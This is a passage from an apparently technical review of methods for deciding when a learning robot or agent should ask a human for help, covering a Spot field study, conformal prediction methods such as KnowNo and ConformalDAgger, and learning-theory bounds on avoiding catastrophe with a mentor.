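The learned policy did best throughout. LinUCB achieved about three-quarters of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the fixed rule with simulated experts, and about three-fifths with novices. Much of the benefit therefore comes from taking the situation into account, and planning ahead adds less. The simulated operators responded immediately, which real ones do not.

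Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute sessions: one without calls, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. They also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected.

| Measure | No calls | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Calls per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
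| Calls followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot thus explored more while calling less often, and its operators reported a lower workload. Recovery was slightly faster than with the fixed rule, and participants differed in how useful they found the calls, but neither difference was statistically significant. Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule, but not significantly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed rule's calls easier to understand because they came when the robot had visibly stopped.

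These results are encouraging for a policy trained in simulation and used with real people, but they cover only one task and mostly inexperienced operators. The physical study also did not include the score-based rule or LinUCB, the strongest competitors in simulation. Participants could still follow the robot on a map and step in when they chose, so its calls for help only supplemented their own monitoring.

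The robot learned to recognise when it was making poor progress, which happens often enough to provide plenty of examples, whereas accidents would provide far fewer. It could also only call for help or carry on. If harm is likely and the supervisor probably cannot help, an agent should do neither, and should stop if it can do so safely.

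## Can a rule for asking come with a statistical guarantee?

An agent that asks for help when its uncertainty passes a threshold may still make mistakes below it, and its designer usually has to guess how many. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses examples to set a threshold that limits the error rate. This limit holds on average, and it depends on conditions that an agent tends to violate when it keeps learning.

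### Calibration

A confidence estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, about 80% of the actions that a kitchen arm rates as 80% likely to be correct should be correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used a small language model, a program trained to predict text, to plan a robot's actions. Before it was trained for the task, the model gave high confidence to a wrong action in every test question.

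A designer can correct such estimates directly. If the arm is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the designer can relabel 90% as 70%. But this correction also comes from limited data and may be wrong. Conformal prediction keeps the estimates unchanged and sets the confidence level below which the agent can rule out an action.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose people tell the arm where to put a cup, and a model gives each possible place a probability. The designer sets aside a calibration set of ten past instructions for which the right place is known. "Split" means the model did not train on this set.

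The designer first scores each example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right place, so a high score means the model assigned the right place a low probability. From lowest to highest, the ten scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85.

The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate ε, here 20%, and takes the score with rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

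where N is the number of examples and the brackets mean rounding up. Here (10 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.8, so the designer takes the ninth score, 0.70. For each new instruction, the arm forms a set of all places with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. It acts if the set contains exactly one place and asks otherwise.

| New instruction | Upper shelf | Lower shelf | Sink | Set | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
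| "Put the mug up high" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Upper shelf | Acts |
| "Put the mug on a shelf" | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | Both shelves | Asks |

The N + 1 is the finite-sample correction. It counts the new instruction's score, which is still unknown, along with the ten old ones. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks, so the probability that it is among the nine lowest is 9/11, or 82%. Without the correction, the designer would take the eighth score (10 × 0.8), and the probability would be only 73%.

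The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. A poor model gives the right answers low probabilities, which lowers the threshold for including an answer in the set, so the arm asks more often.

Lower error rates require more examples. With ten examples and a 5% error rate, the formula sets the threshold at the eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the set has to include every place and the arm always asks. Avoiding this takes at least 19 examples for a 5% error rate and 999,999 for a rate of one in a million. Conformal prediction is therefore limited by a shortage of data, as the Blocker is.

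### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the first prominent use of this method to decide when a robot should ask for help. A large language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each of the five letters, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities as confidences to select a set of options. If the set doesn't contain exactly one option, the robot asks a person to choose.

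If the person always answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set. Limiting how often that happens therefore also limits how often the robot's plan is wrong.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so Ren and colleagues score the whole task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. A threshold low enough for that step is low enough for all the others, so the guarantee covers the complete plan.

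They also account for the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. The basic guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, but a designer has only one. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a true rate below 81%. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, the designer has to calibrate for about 89%, which makes the system ask more questions.

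In the table below, one robot sorted toy food according to a person's preferences but knew only some of them. Another moved and disposed of objects in an office kitchen. Simple Set adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. Ren and colleagues tuned that total so both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
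|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for plans and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of attempts at the sorting task. The researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so ordinary use might require fewer questions. Labelling 400 calibration examples took another 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

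The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee assumes that the arm can carry out the plan and that the text describes the scene correctly. Conformal prediction kept the right-plan rate at 87% even with GPT-3.5, an older and worse language model that was biased towards options D and E, but the person had to help more often, and the help rate rose to 86%.

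### Fewer questions and wider guarantees

Later researchers have tried to ask fewer questions while keeping the guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained their language model to produce smaller sets. When the right action is in the set, their training penalises the model if the strongest competing action is there too. In a grid world with a 95% target, the help rate fell from 12.7% of steps with ordinary training to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without any help rose from 41% to 50%. Both versions succeeded in 98.7% of missions, so they still asked for help more often than the target required.

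KnowNo assumes that the robot can execute any plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), addresses this assumption. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model, and has a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) compare the outcomes with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If the conformal set contains just one movement, the robot carries it out. If the set contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and correct it.

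Answering a question in words takes a person much less effort than taking over the robot, so separating the two reduces the work. When the robot had to insert a block into a hole, people intervened on 5% of steps, compared with 6% for HG-DAgger and 26% for EnsembleDAgger. In simulation, the rates were 6%, 20% and 27%. These figures count each question as one step and leave out the time people spend watching, so they understate the saving over HG-DAgger.

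A right choice at each step matters less to most users than a finished task. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore calibrate on the outcomes of complete attempts. Their robot predicts how far its action differs from an expert's, much as SafeDAgger does, and asks above a threshold λ. The researchers run every candidate threshold on every calibration task with the expert available, and count the failures F. A threshold passes if

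Pr(B ≤ F) ≤ δ/K

where B is the number of failures to expect if the true failure rate were exactly the highest acceptable one, K is the number of thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance of approving a bad one. Among those that pass, they choose the threshold with the fewest requests.

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, and the designer tests ten thresholds on 100 tasks each with δ = 5%. A threshold then passes only if it leads to at most two failures. Testing all ten takes 1,000 full attempts with an expert on call, which is practical in a simulator but expensive with a real arm. In simulated tests, robots that asked for help had success rates 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher on average than similar robots that never asked, and they reached the target rate in most settings.

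Conformal risk control extends the method from wrong answers to other kinds of loss. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) applied it in *CORA* to agents that operate a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the system carries out the action only if the score is at most τ. It uses the largest τ for which

(harmful actions let through in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration actions and α is the risk budget. With n = 999 and α = 1%, at most nine harmful actions may get through.

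Feng and colleagues describe this as keeping harmful actions below 1% of those the agent carries out by itself. But the formula averages over all proposed actions, including those the system stops. If the system lets half of them through, 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful. On 150 deliberately harmful tasks, the harm rate was 4.4% with CORA and 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard. On a measure of whether each task was handled correctly, CORA scored 80% and AutoGLM 44%. CORA was better at telling when to step in, but this test doesn't show that it reduced harm.

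### What an average leaves out

Like a limit on expected cost, a limit on the average error rate can be met even when the system fails in the cases that matter. Suppose the arm faces 1,000 situations, and someone's hand is in the way in 50 of them. If the arm hits the hand all 50 times but acts correctly in the other 950 situations, it still meets a 95% target. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's guarantee as marginal, meaning that it holds on average across situations but not necessarily in any particular one.

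A designer could calibrate separately on situations with people nearby. That would help if someone had identified the dangerous group of situations in advance and collected enough examples of it. Conformal prediction can't make up for missing examples, and a worst-case bound on catastrophes needs a different kind of theory.

The guaranteed average also applies only to situations like those in the calibration set. Wang and colleagues tried their planner, without recalibrating it, in a differently shaped world with new objects, and it still succeeded in 98.1% of 80 missions. That result is encouraging, but the guarantee did not cover the new world.

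An agent that keeps learning causes such a shift itself, as it does for a Blocker, and its confidence estimates also change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated for one policy is not directly valid for the next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that past data determine the new policy, which in turn determines what data come next. The examples are then no longer exchangeable.

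### Guarantees for an agent that keeps learning

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate after each update, as Yuan and colleagues do. This works if updates are rare, but each round can require new labels. If the agent updates every hour, calibration could take more of a person's time than answering the questions it avoids.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses old data instead. It starts with a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new one may depart from it. The designer doesn't know how the world will respond to the new policy but does know how its action probabilities differ from the safe policy's. If the safe policy uses a quick grip 10% of the time and the new one 40%, each recorded outcome of a quick grip counts four times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The method caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and the cap is set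 by calibration so that the expected risk stays within the user's limit.

This method addresses the shift the agent causes, provided the environment stays the same. Actions the safe policy never took remain off limits, because they have no outcomes to reweight. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, the choice of data to label, and the design of biological molecules, so its value for a robot with a supervisor is still unproven.

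Online conformal methods drop the fixed calibration set and adjust the threshold during use. One of them, quantile tracking, applies the update

q_new = q + γ(err − α)

where q sets the width of an interval around the agent's predicted action and γ is a step size. The value of err is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and α is the target miss rate. With α = 10% and γ = 1 cm, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 cm and each hit narrows it by 0.1 cm. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% even if the situations change.

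The update needs the expert's action at every step, which a supervisor who is trying to save time won't provide. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) therefore updates only when there is an expert action, and divides the adjustment by the probability p of getting one. If p is 20%, each adjustment is five times larger. With the paper's method, ConformalDAgger, the robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

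They compared ConformalDAgger with EnsembleDAgger on a simulated arm carrying a cup to a place the expert preferred. In the sixth round of practice, the expert switched to a new place. The share of steps with expert input rose at once from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time, while EnsembleDAgger's missed it every time just after the switch. The extra help let ConformalDAgger's robot learn the new preference sooner.

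The same pattern appeared when a real robot arm wiped a line off a whiteboard and its expert changed from straight strokes to zigzags. An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can stay low after such a change because the scene still resembles the training data. ConformalDAgger's advantage was limited to cases where the expert's behaviour changed. It did about as well as the other methods when that behaviour stayed the same, and no better than EnsembleDAgger when the arm started from a new position.

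The robot also depended on unrequested feedback, because a confident robot would otherwise have no way to find out that the expert had changed. In the main experiments, the expert gave input with a probability of 20% at each step, whether or not the robot asked. A person who has to contribute that often can hardly work elsewhere.

A long-run guarantee is also weak protection against catastrophes. A 10% miss rate over 10,000 steps allows the first 1,000 to all be misses, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. Khosravi and Huo (2026) object in *Conformal Selective Acting* that a later average cannot undo an incident. They offer a bound for language models that continue to learn in places such as hospitals. With high probability, the share of errors among released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate.

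Their method accumulates evidence for each possible threshold and uses a threshold only once that evidence is strong enough. It requires an automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong, and assumptions about how fast the model's reliability can change. A robot working among people rarely has such a checker other than the supervisor, whose time the designer wants to save. The margin is also widest at the start, when a learning agent is most likely to do harm.

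### Yielding to an expert the agent has never met

All these methods need some feedback from the setting in which the agent will work, or from a safe policy that has acted there. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without such feedback. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), an agent called the novice masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces harder or different tasks with an expert available to take over. Before it has seen either the new tasks or the expert, the novice must have a rule for when to hand over control and when to take it back.

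The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The experts are programs. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step, and the score combines results for several fractions, from small to large. At the largest fraction, an agent that always hands control to the expert has a net reward of about zero.

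Most rules for asking have a setting, such as a confidence threshold, that the designer must choose without testing it on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore use the training tasks to simulate the new ones. They train a weakened novice on only a few of the training tasks, so that it struggles with the rest. In the simulation, the weakened novice stands in for the novice, and the fully trained novice stands in for the expert. The designer picks the setting that does best in this simulation.

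The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies. Some methods asked when the novice's action probabilities showed low confidence, and others when a separate network flagged the situation as unfamiliar. The simplest asked at random, at a frequency chosen in rehearsal. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated rules in several.

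To estimate the best achievable score, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with full access to the new tasks and the expert. The other methods often scored well below this policy, especially in the video games and robot tasks. Their simple rules, which relied on a single threshold on confidence or novelty, were evidently too crude. Replacing them with policies trained on the real test tasks brought large gains in ten environments. The rehearsal mattered less, since choosing settings on the test tasks instead improved the results noticeably in only two games.

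The rehearsal probably looks better in these experiments than it would elsewhere. It requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitably weak novice. Also, the scores measure average reward, so they don't show which rules would have prevented a catastrophe.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies with full access did better when they could see the raw scene than when they saw only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop a readily usable sense of when it needs help.

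## Can an agent provably avoid catastrophe while asking less and less?

Conformal methods limit how often an agent errs on average, but a single catastrophe can ruin a whole run. Some learning theorists have therefore proved limits on the total chance of catastrophe over a run for agents that can ask a mentor for help. As runs get longer, these agents become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. But the proofs require strong assumptions, and the share may shrink too slowly to save the mentor much time.

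### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why the agent needs a mentor. The agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0. If the agent picks the left action with probability q, it ends up in Hell with probability q when Hell is on the left, and with probability 1 − q when Hell is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so for any rule the agent might use, there is a world in which it loses at least half the available reward on average.

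Better exploration doesn't help, because the agent has no data before it chooses and can't benefit from data it collects afterwards. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state like Hell a trap and points out that algorithms with good guarantees in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a random exploration phase.

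A mentor solves the problem with one answer, because the agent learns which action the mentor would take before it has to try either. But a real environment contains many such choices, so the number of questions matters.

### Why low average regret still permits a catastrophe

Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than a reference policy would. The reference is usually the best possible policy, but much of the work on asking for help uses the mentor's policy instead. The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, meaning that the total over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average per step approaches zero.

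Sublinear regret is too weak a guarantee when mistakes are irreparable. An agent whose regret grows as √T has a total regret of 1,000 after a million steps, or an average of 0.001 per step. That may be acceptable if each unit of regret is a broken plate, but not if it is a serious injury, since the agent would have caused 1,000 of them. To rule out catastrophe, total regret has to approach zero as T grows, which theorists call subconstant regret.

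Some definitions of regret don't reflect catastrophes. They compare the agent with the reference policy in the states the agent reaches, so an agent in Hell has no further regret because all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues avoid this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret after 1,000 steps is 999.

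### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start with a simpler problem in which the agent only has to stay safe. At step t, the agent observes a situation x_t and either picks an action y_t or queries the mentor, who then shows the action π^m(x_t). The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

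R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Suppose a kitchen arm runs for 1,000 steps. If the mentor's payoff is 0.9999 at every step, the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 90.5%. If the agent's payoff is 0.9998 at every step, its probability is 81.9%. The agent's regret is the difference between these probabilities, 0.086, even though the payoffs differ by only 0.0001 per step.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice it is only possible to see whether a catastrophe happened, and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

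|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current situation, x′ is another one, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. If the agent is in x and takes the action the mentor would take in x′, its risk rises by at most L times that distance. Suppose L is 0.01 per centimetre, and the mentor has shown how to move a cup when a person's hand is 30 cm away. If the hand is now 27 cm away and nothing else has changed, the same action adds at most 3 percentage points to the risk. The assumption provides no information about actions the mentor has never taken in a similar situation.

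### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case expected regret that approaches 1, the maximum, as T grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe in an environment where the mentor never would. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

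The proof uses an environment where each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is safe in each one. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section, but in the middle it falls to 1 − L/(2f), the lowest value that local generalization allows. The agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another, so it has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

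The proof uses about √(gT) sections, where g is the number of queries. There must be far more sections than queries, so that most sections never get one. But if there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would do too little harm. For L = 1, an agent that was wrong at every step would then still survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

A run with a million steps, 100 queries and L = 1 has 10,000 sections. The agent makes no query in at least 99% of them, so it takes about 495,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 0.0025%. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about four in a million.

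The mentor in this proof follows a rule as irregular as a list of coin tosses. To exclude such mentors, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class's VC dimension is one measure of how hard it is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the class's policies can produce every possible combination of answers.

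The set of rules of the form "stop if a hand is closer than c centimetres" has a VC dimension of 1. For a single distance, the arm may stop or carry on, depending on c. But for two different distances, no value of c makes it stop for the farther hand and carry on for the nearer one.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning that each is drawn from a distribution that isn't too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter requirement, and even the stopping rules fail it because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

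### Follow a learned policy, but ask when far from known cases

The agent starts with a list of candidate policies that approximates the mentor's policy class, and gives each a weight. With a small probability at each step, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. Otherwise it draws a policy, favoring those with higher weights, and checks which action that policy would take.

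Before acting, the agent searches its stored cases for the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is more than ε^(1/n) away, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new case. Otherwise, it acts alone. A robot arm that has only seen its mentor swing left with nobody nearby will therefore ask before swinging left beside a person.

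The random queries limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the harm from each one to L·ε^(1/n). Multiplying the two gives the bound on regret. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but increases the number of queries. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), Plaut and colleagues get

expected regret: O((dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T)

expected queries: O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ))

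Here d is the VC dimension, D is the largest distance between two situations the agent meets, and σ measures smoothness and is small when situations are highly concentrated. O(…) means "at most a constant times". The regret bound and the number of queries divided by T both approach zero as T grows.

The total risk is lower over a longer run, even though every extra step adds some risk, because the agent is given T in advance and chooses its settings accordingly. For a longer run, it uses a stricter distance limit from the first step.

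The bounds fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the query bound for a million steps is T^(5/6), or about 100,000 queries, in one dimension. In ten dimensions it is T^(41/42), or about 720,000 queries, nearly three-quarters of the steps. For the same million steps, the factor T^(−1/(2n+1)) in the regret bound is 0.01 in one dimension and 0.52 in ten. A ten-dimensional run would need 10⁴² steps to bring this factor down to 0.01.

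The calculation is also impractical. With a VC dimension of 5, one-dimensional situations and a million steps, the list of candidate policies in the proof can have up to about 10²⁸ entries, and the agent has to keep a weight for each one.

### From staying safe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to Markov decision processes in which the agent earns reward, some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. They use three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

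Suppose the run lasts a million steps, situations have one dimension, L is 1, and the mentor's class has a Littlestone dimension of 5. A standard algorithm that sees the mentor's answer after every step then makes at most five mistakes.

The agent queries at random steps, on average k out of T, and learns only from those answers. This multiplies the bound on expected mistakes by at most T/k. For T = 1,000,000 and k = T^(3/4), or about 32,000 queries, the bound rises from 5 to 158.

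The agent also queries whenever the nearest relevant case is more than ε away. With ε = T^(−1/2) = 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 158 × 0.001, or about 0.16.

The last reduction, from safety to reward, leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The safety bound therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into any given set of bad states. If the agent is unlikely to reach bad states that the mentor would have avoided, it can't earn much less reward than the mentor. They prove that its regret in reward is at most about T times the bound on its added risk. In the example, this limit is about 158,000 out of a possible million.

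In general, for smooth situations, the result is

expected regret: O(L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ))

expected queries: O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]))

where E[Dⁿ] is the expected value of Dⁿ. Both bounds are sublinear, so the average shortfall in reward and the share of steps with a query approach zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible moves and infinitely many states. By the same rough calculation as before, a million steps now take about 32,000 queries in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The improvement over the earlier algorithm is large in one dimension but modest in ten.

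The result requires local generalization for the effects of actions, which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states change only slightly. The agent must also observe the full state, know the class that contains the mentor's policy, and measure distances between states perfectly. It doesn't need to know L or the environment's rules. The mentor may be suboptimal but has to follow a fixed policy. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

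### A mentor who only has to avoid traps

Earlier researchers used Bayesian methods, in which the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world and updates these probabilities with every observation. In Kosoy's version, the agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") behaves in it.

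The mentor must be "ε-sane", meaning that in every state, the mentor only takes actions that avoid traps, and takes a long-term optimal action with a probability above ε. (This ε is unrelated to the distance limit.) Such a mentor can be very inefficient. If the kitchen contains no traps, even someone who moves the arm at random qualifies, as long as ε is small enough.

The agent divides its time into intervals. At the start of each one, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act instead.

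The number of these handovers is limited because the agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty and each handover reduces it on average. Suppose the arm plans to push a stuck drawer. Under one hypothesis the mentor sometimes pushes it, and under another the mentor never does, because it would break. Whatever the mentor does next changes the agent's beliefs. The agent also drops hypotheses once they become sufficiently improbable. Otherwise a remote possibility could keep it asking forever, but dropping hypotheses creates a small risk of discarding the true one.

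Kosoy measures the length of a run by the discount factor γ. If h = 1/(1 − γ) is the number of steps over which rewards matter, regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of handovers as h^(1/4). For h = 1,000,000, regret is about 32,000 and the number of handovers is about 32, ignoring constant factors. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up much better than its mentor.

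But the omitted factors are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, they make the bound on handovers about 560 times higher, or roughly 18,000. They make the regret bound at least 82 times higher, which exceeds the total available reward unless an unspecified constant in the formula is small. The result also covers only finite numbers of states and actions. The agent can compute its beliefs over a short list of hypotheses, but such a list is unlikely to contain an accurate description of a real kitchen, and the computation is generally intractable for a realistic set.

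### A pessimist that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite set of world models, including ones in which the rules change over time. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns to them exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

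An invented example shows how β changes the agent's behaviour. The arm can carry a cup by a quick route or a slow one, and the last two columns give the value of each route.

| World model | Probability | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter is clear | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The counter is cluttered | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Someone is about to reach across | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| All others | 2% | – | – |

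With β = 0.85, the agent keeps the first two models. The worst-case values are 0.8 for the quick route and 0.7 for the slow one, so it takes the quick route. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the third model. The worst-case values become 0 for the quick route and 0.6 for the slow one, so the agent takes the slow route, although the quick one has the higher average value.

A pessimistic agent explores very little, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands control to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the mentor's calculated value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent has a 15% chance of handing over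 control. It always hands over control if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety result is that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before unless the mentor does so first.

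To see why, take any event E, such as spilling boiling water on someone. The agent's set of models includes one that matches the real world until E happens and gives no reward from then on. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another action or asks.

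The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the model in which E ends all reward. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the probability of failure is at most 1%. Nobody has to define or anticipate E, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The mentor's policy must be among the agent's mentor models, and the designer must trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. The guarantee for an event E ends once E has happened, even if the mentor caused it. The guarantee also applies to harmless or welcome novelties, so a very pessimistic agent may avoid useful new actions until the mentor has demonstrated them.

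In general, nobody can compute this agent's beliefs or its worst-case plans in a reasonable time. Cohen and Hutter describe it as tractable only for very simple sets of models. The result on asking is also purely asymptotic, so the probability of asking approaches zero, but there is no bound on how many questions come first.

### When the mentor makes mistakes

Since Plaut and colleagues measure safety relative to the mentor, the guarantee means little if the mentor is dangerous. A mentor with a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has almost no chance of getting through a million steps. Any agent, however reckless, then has regret close to or below zero. For a 99% chance of getting through, the mentor's risk must be no more than about one in 100 million per step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may be better not to build the application if no almost perfectly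 safe mentor exists.

Occasional slips cause a different problem because the theory assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy and would repeat a mistake whenever the same situation recurred. A tired person may give a bad answer once and never repeat it, but the agent stores the answer and may use it in similar situations. In Kosoy's algorithm, a single slip into a trap contradicts the true hypothesis, so the agent permanently discards that hypothesis. The takeovers in the *Q-OIL* experiments showed that people do make such mistakes.

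An agent could try to learn what errors its mentor makes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds the regret of a system that pays for expert answers and learns how to correct them. The bound includes the errors the system makes while learning the corrections. This approach is sensible when mistakes are recoverable, but when they are catastrophic, even one of those errors may be unacceptable.

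Cohen and Hutter nevertheless give a good reason to prefer a mentor who acts to a supervisor who vetoes. A person may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out. An agent that stays close to the mentor's behaviour can benefit from this, whereas a veto works only if the person recognises the danger in time.

### What counts as similar?

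Local generalization requires a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, they argue, a better description would place the two spots far apart.

The agent doesn't have to construct this description, but it does need the correct distance to the nearest stored case. A transparent glass on the counter may change only a few pixels in a robot's camera image but still change which movements are safe. If the agent measures the scenes with and without the glass as close, it acts without asking and the guarantee no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has such a detector, and practical novelty signals, such as disagreement among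 networks, fall well short of it.

The assumption cannot be dropped either. If any departure from the mentor's action is certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent must make no mistakes at all. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible with a sublinear number of queries, even for smooth situations and a learnable class.

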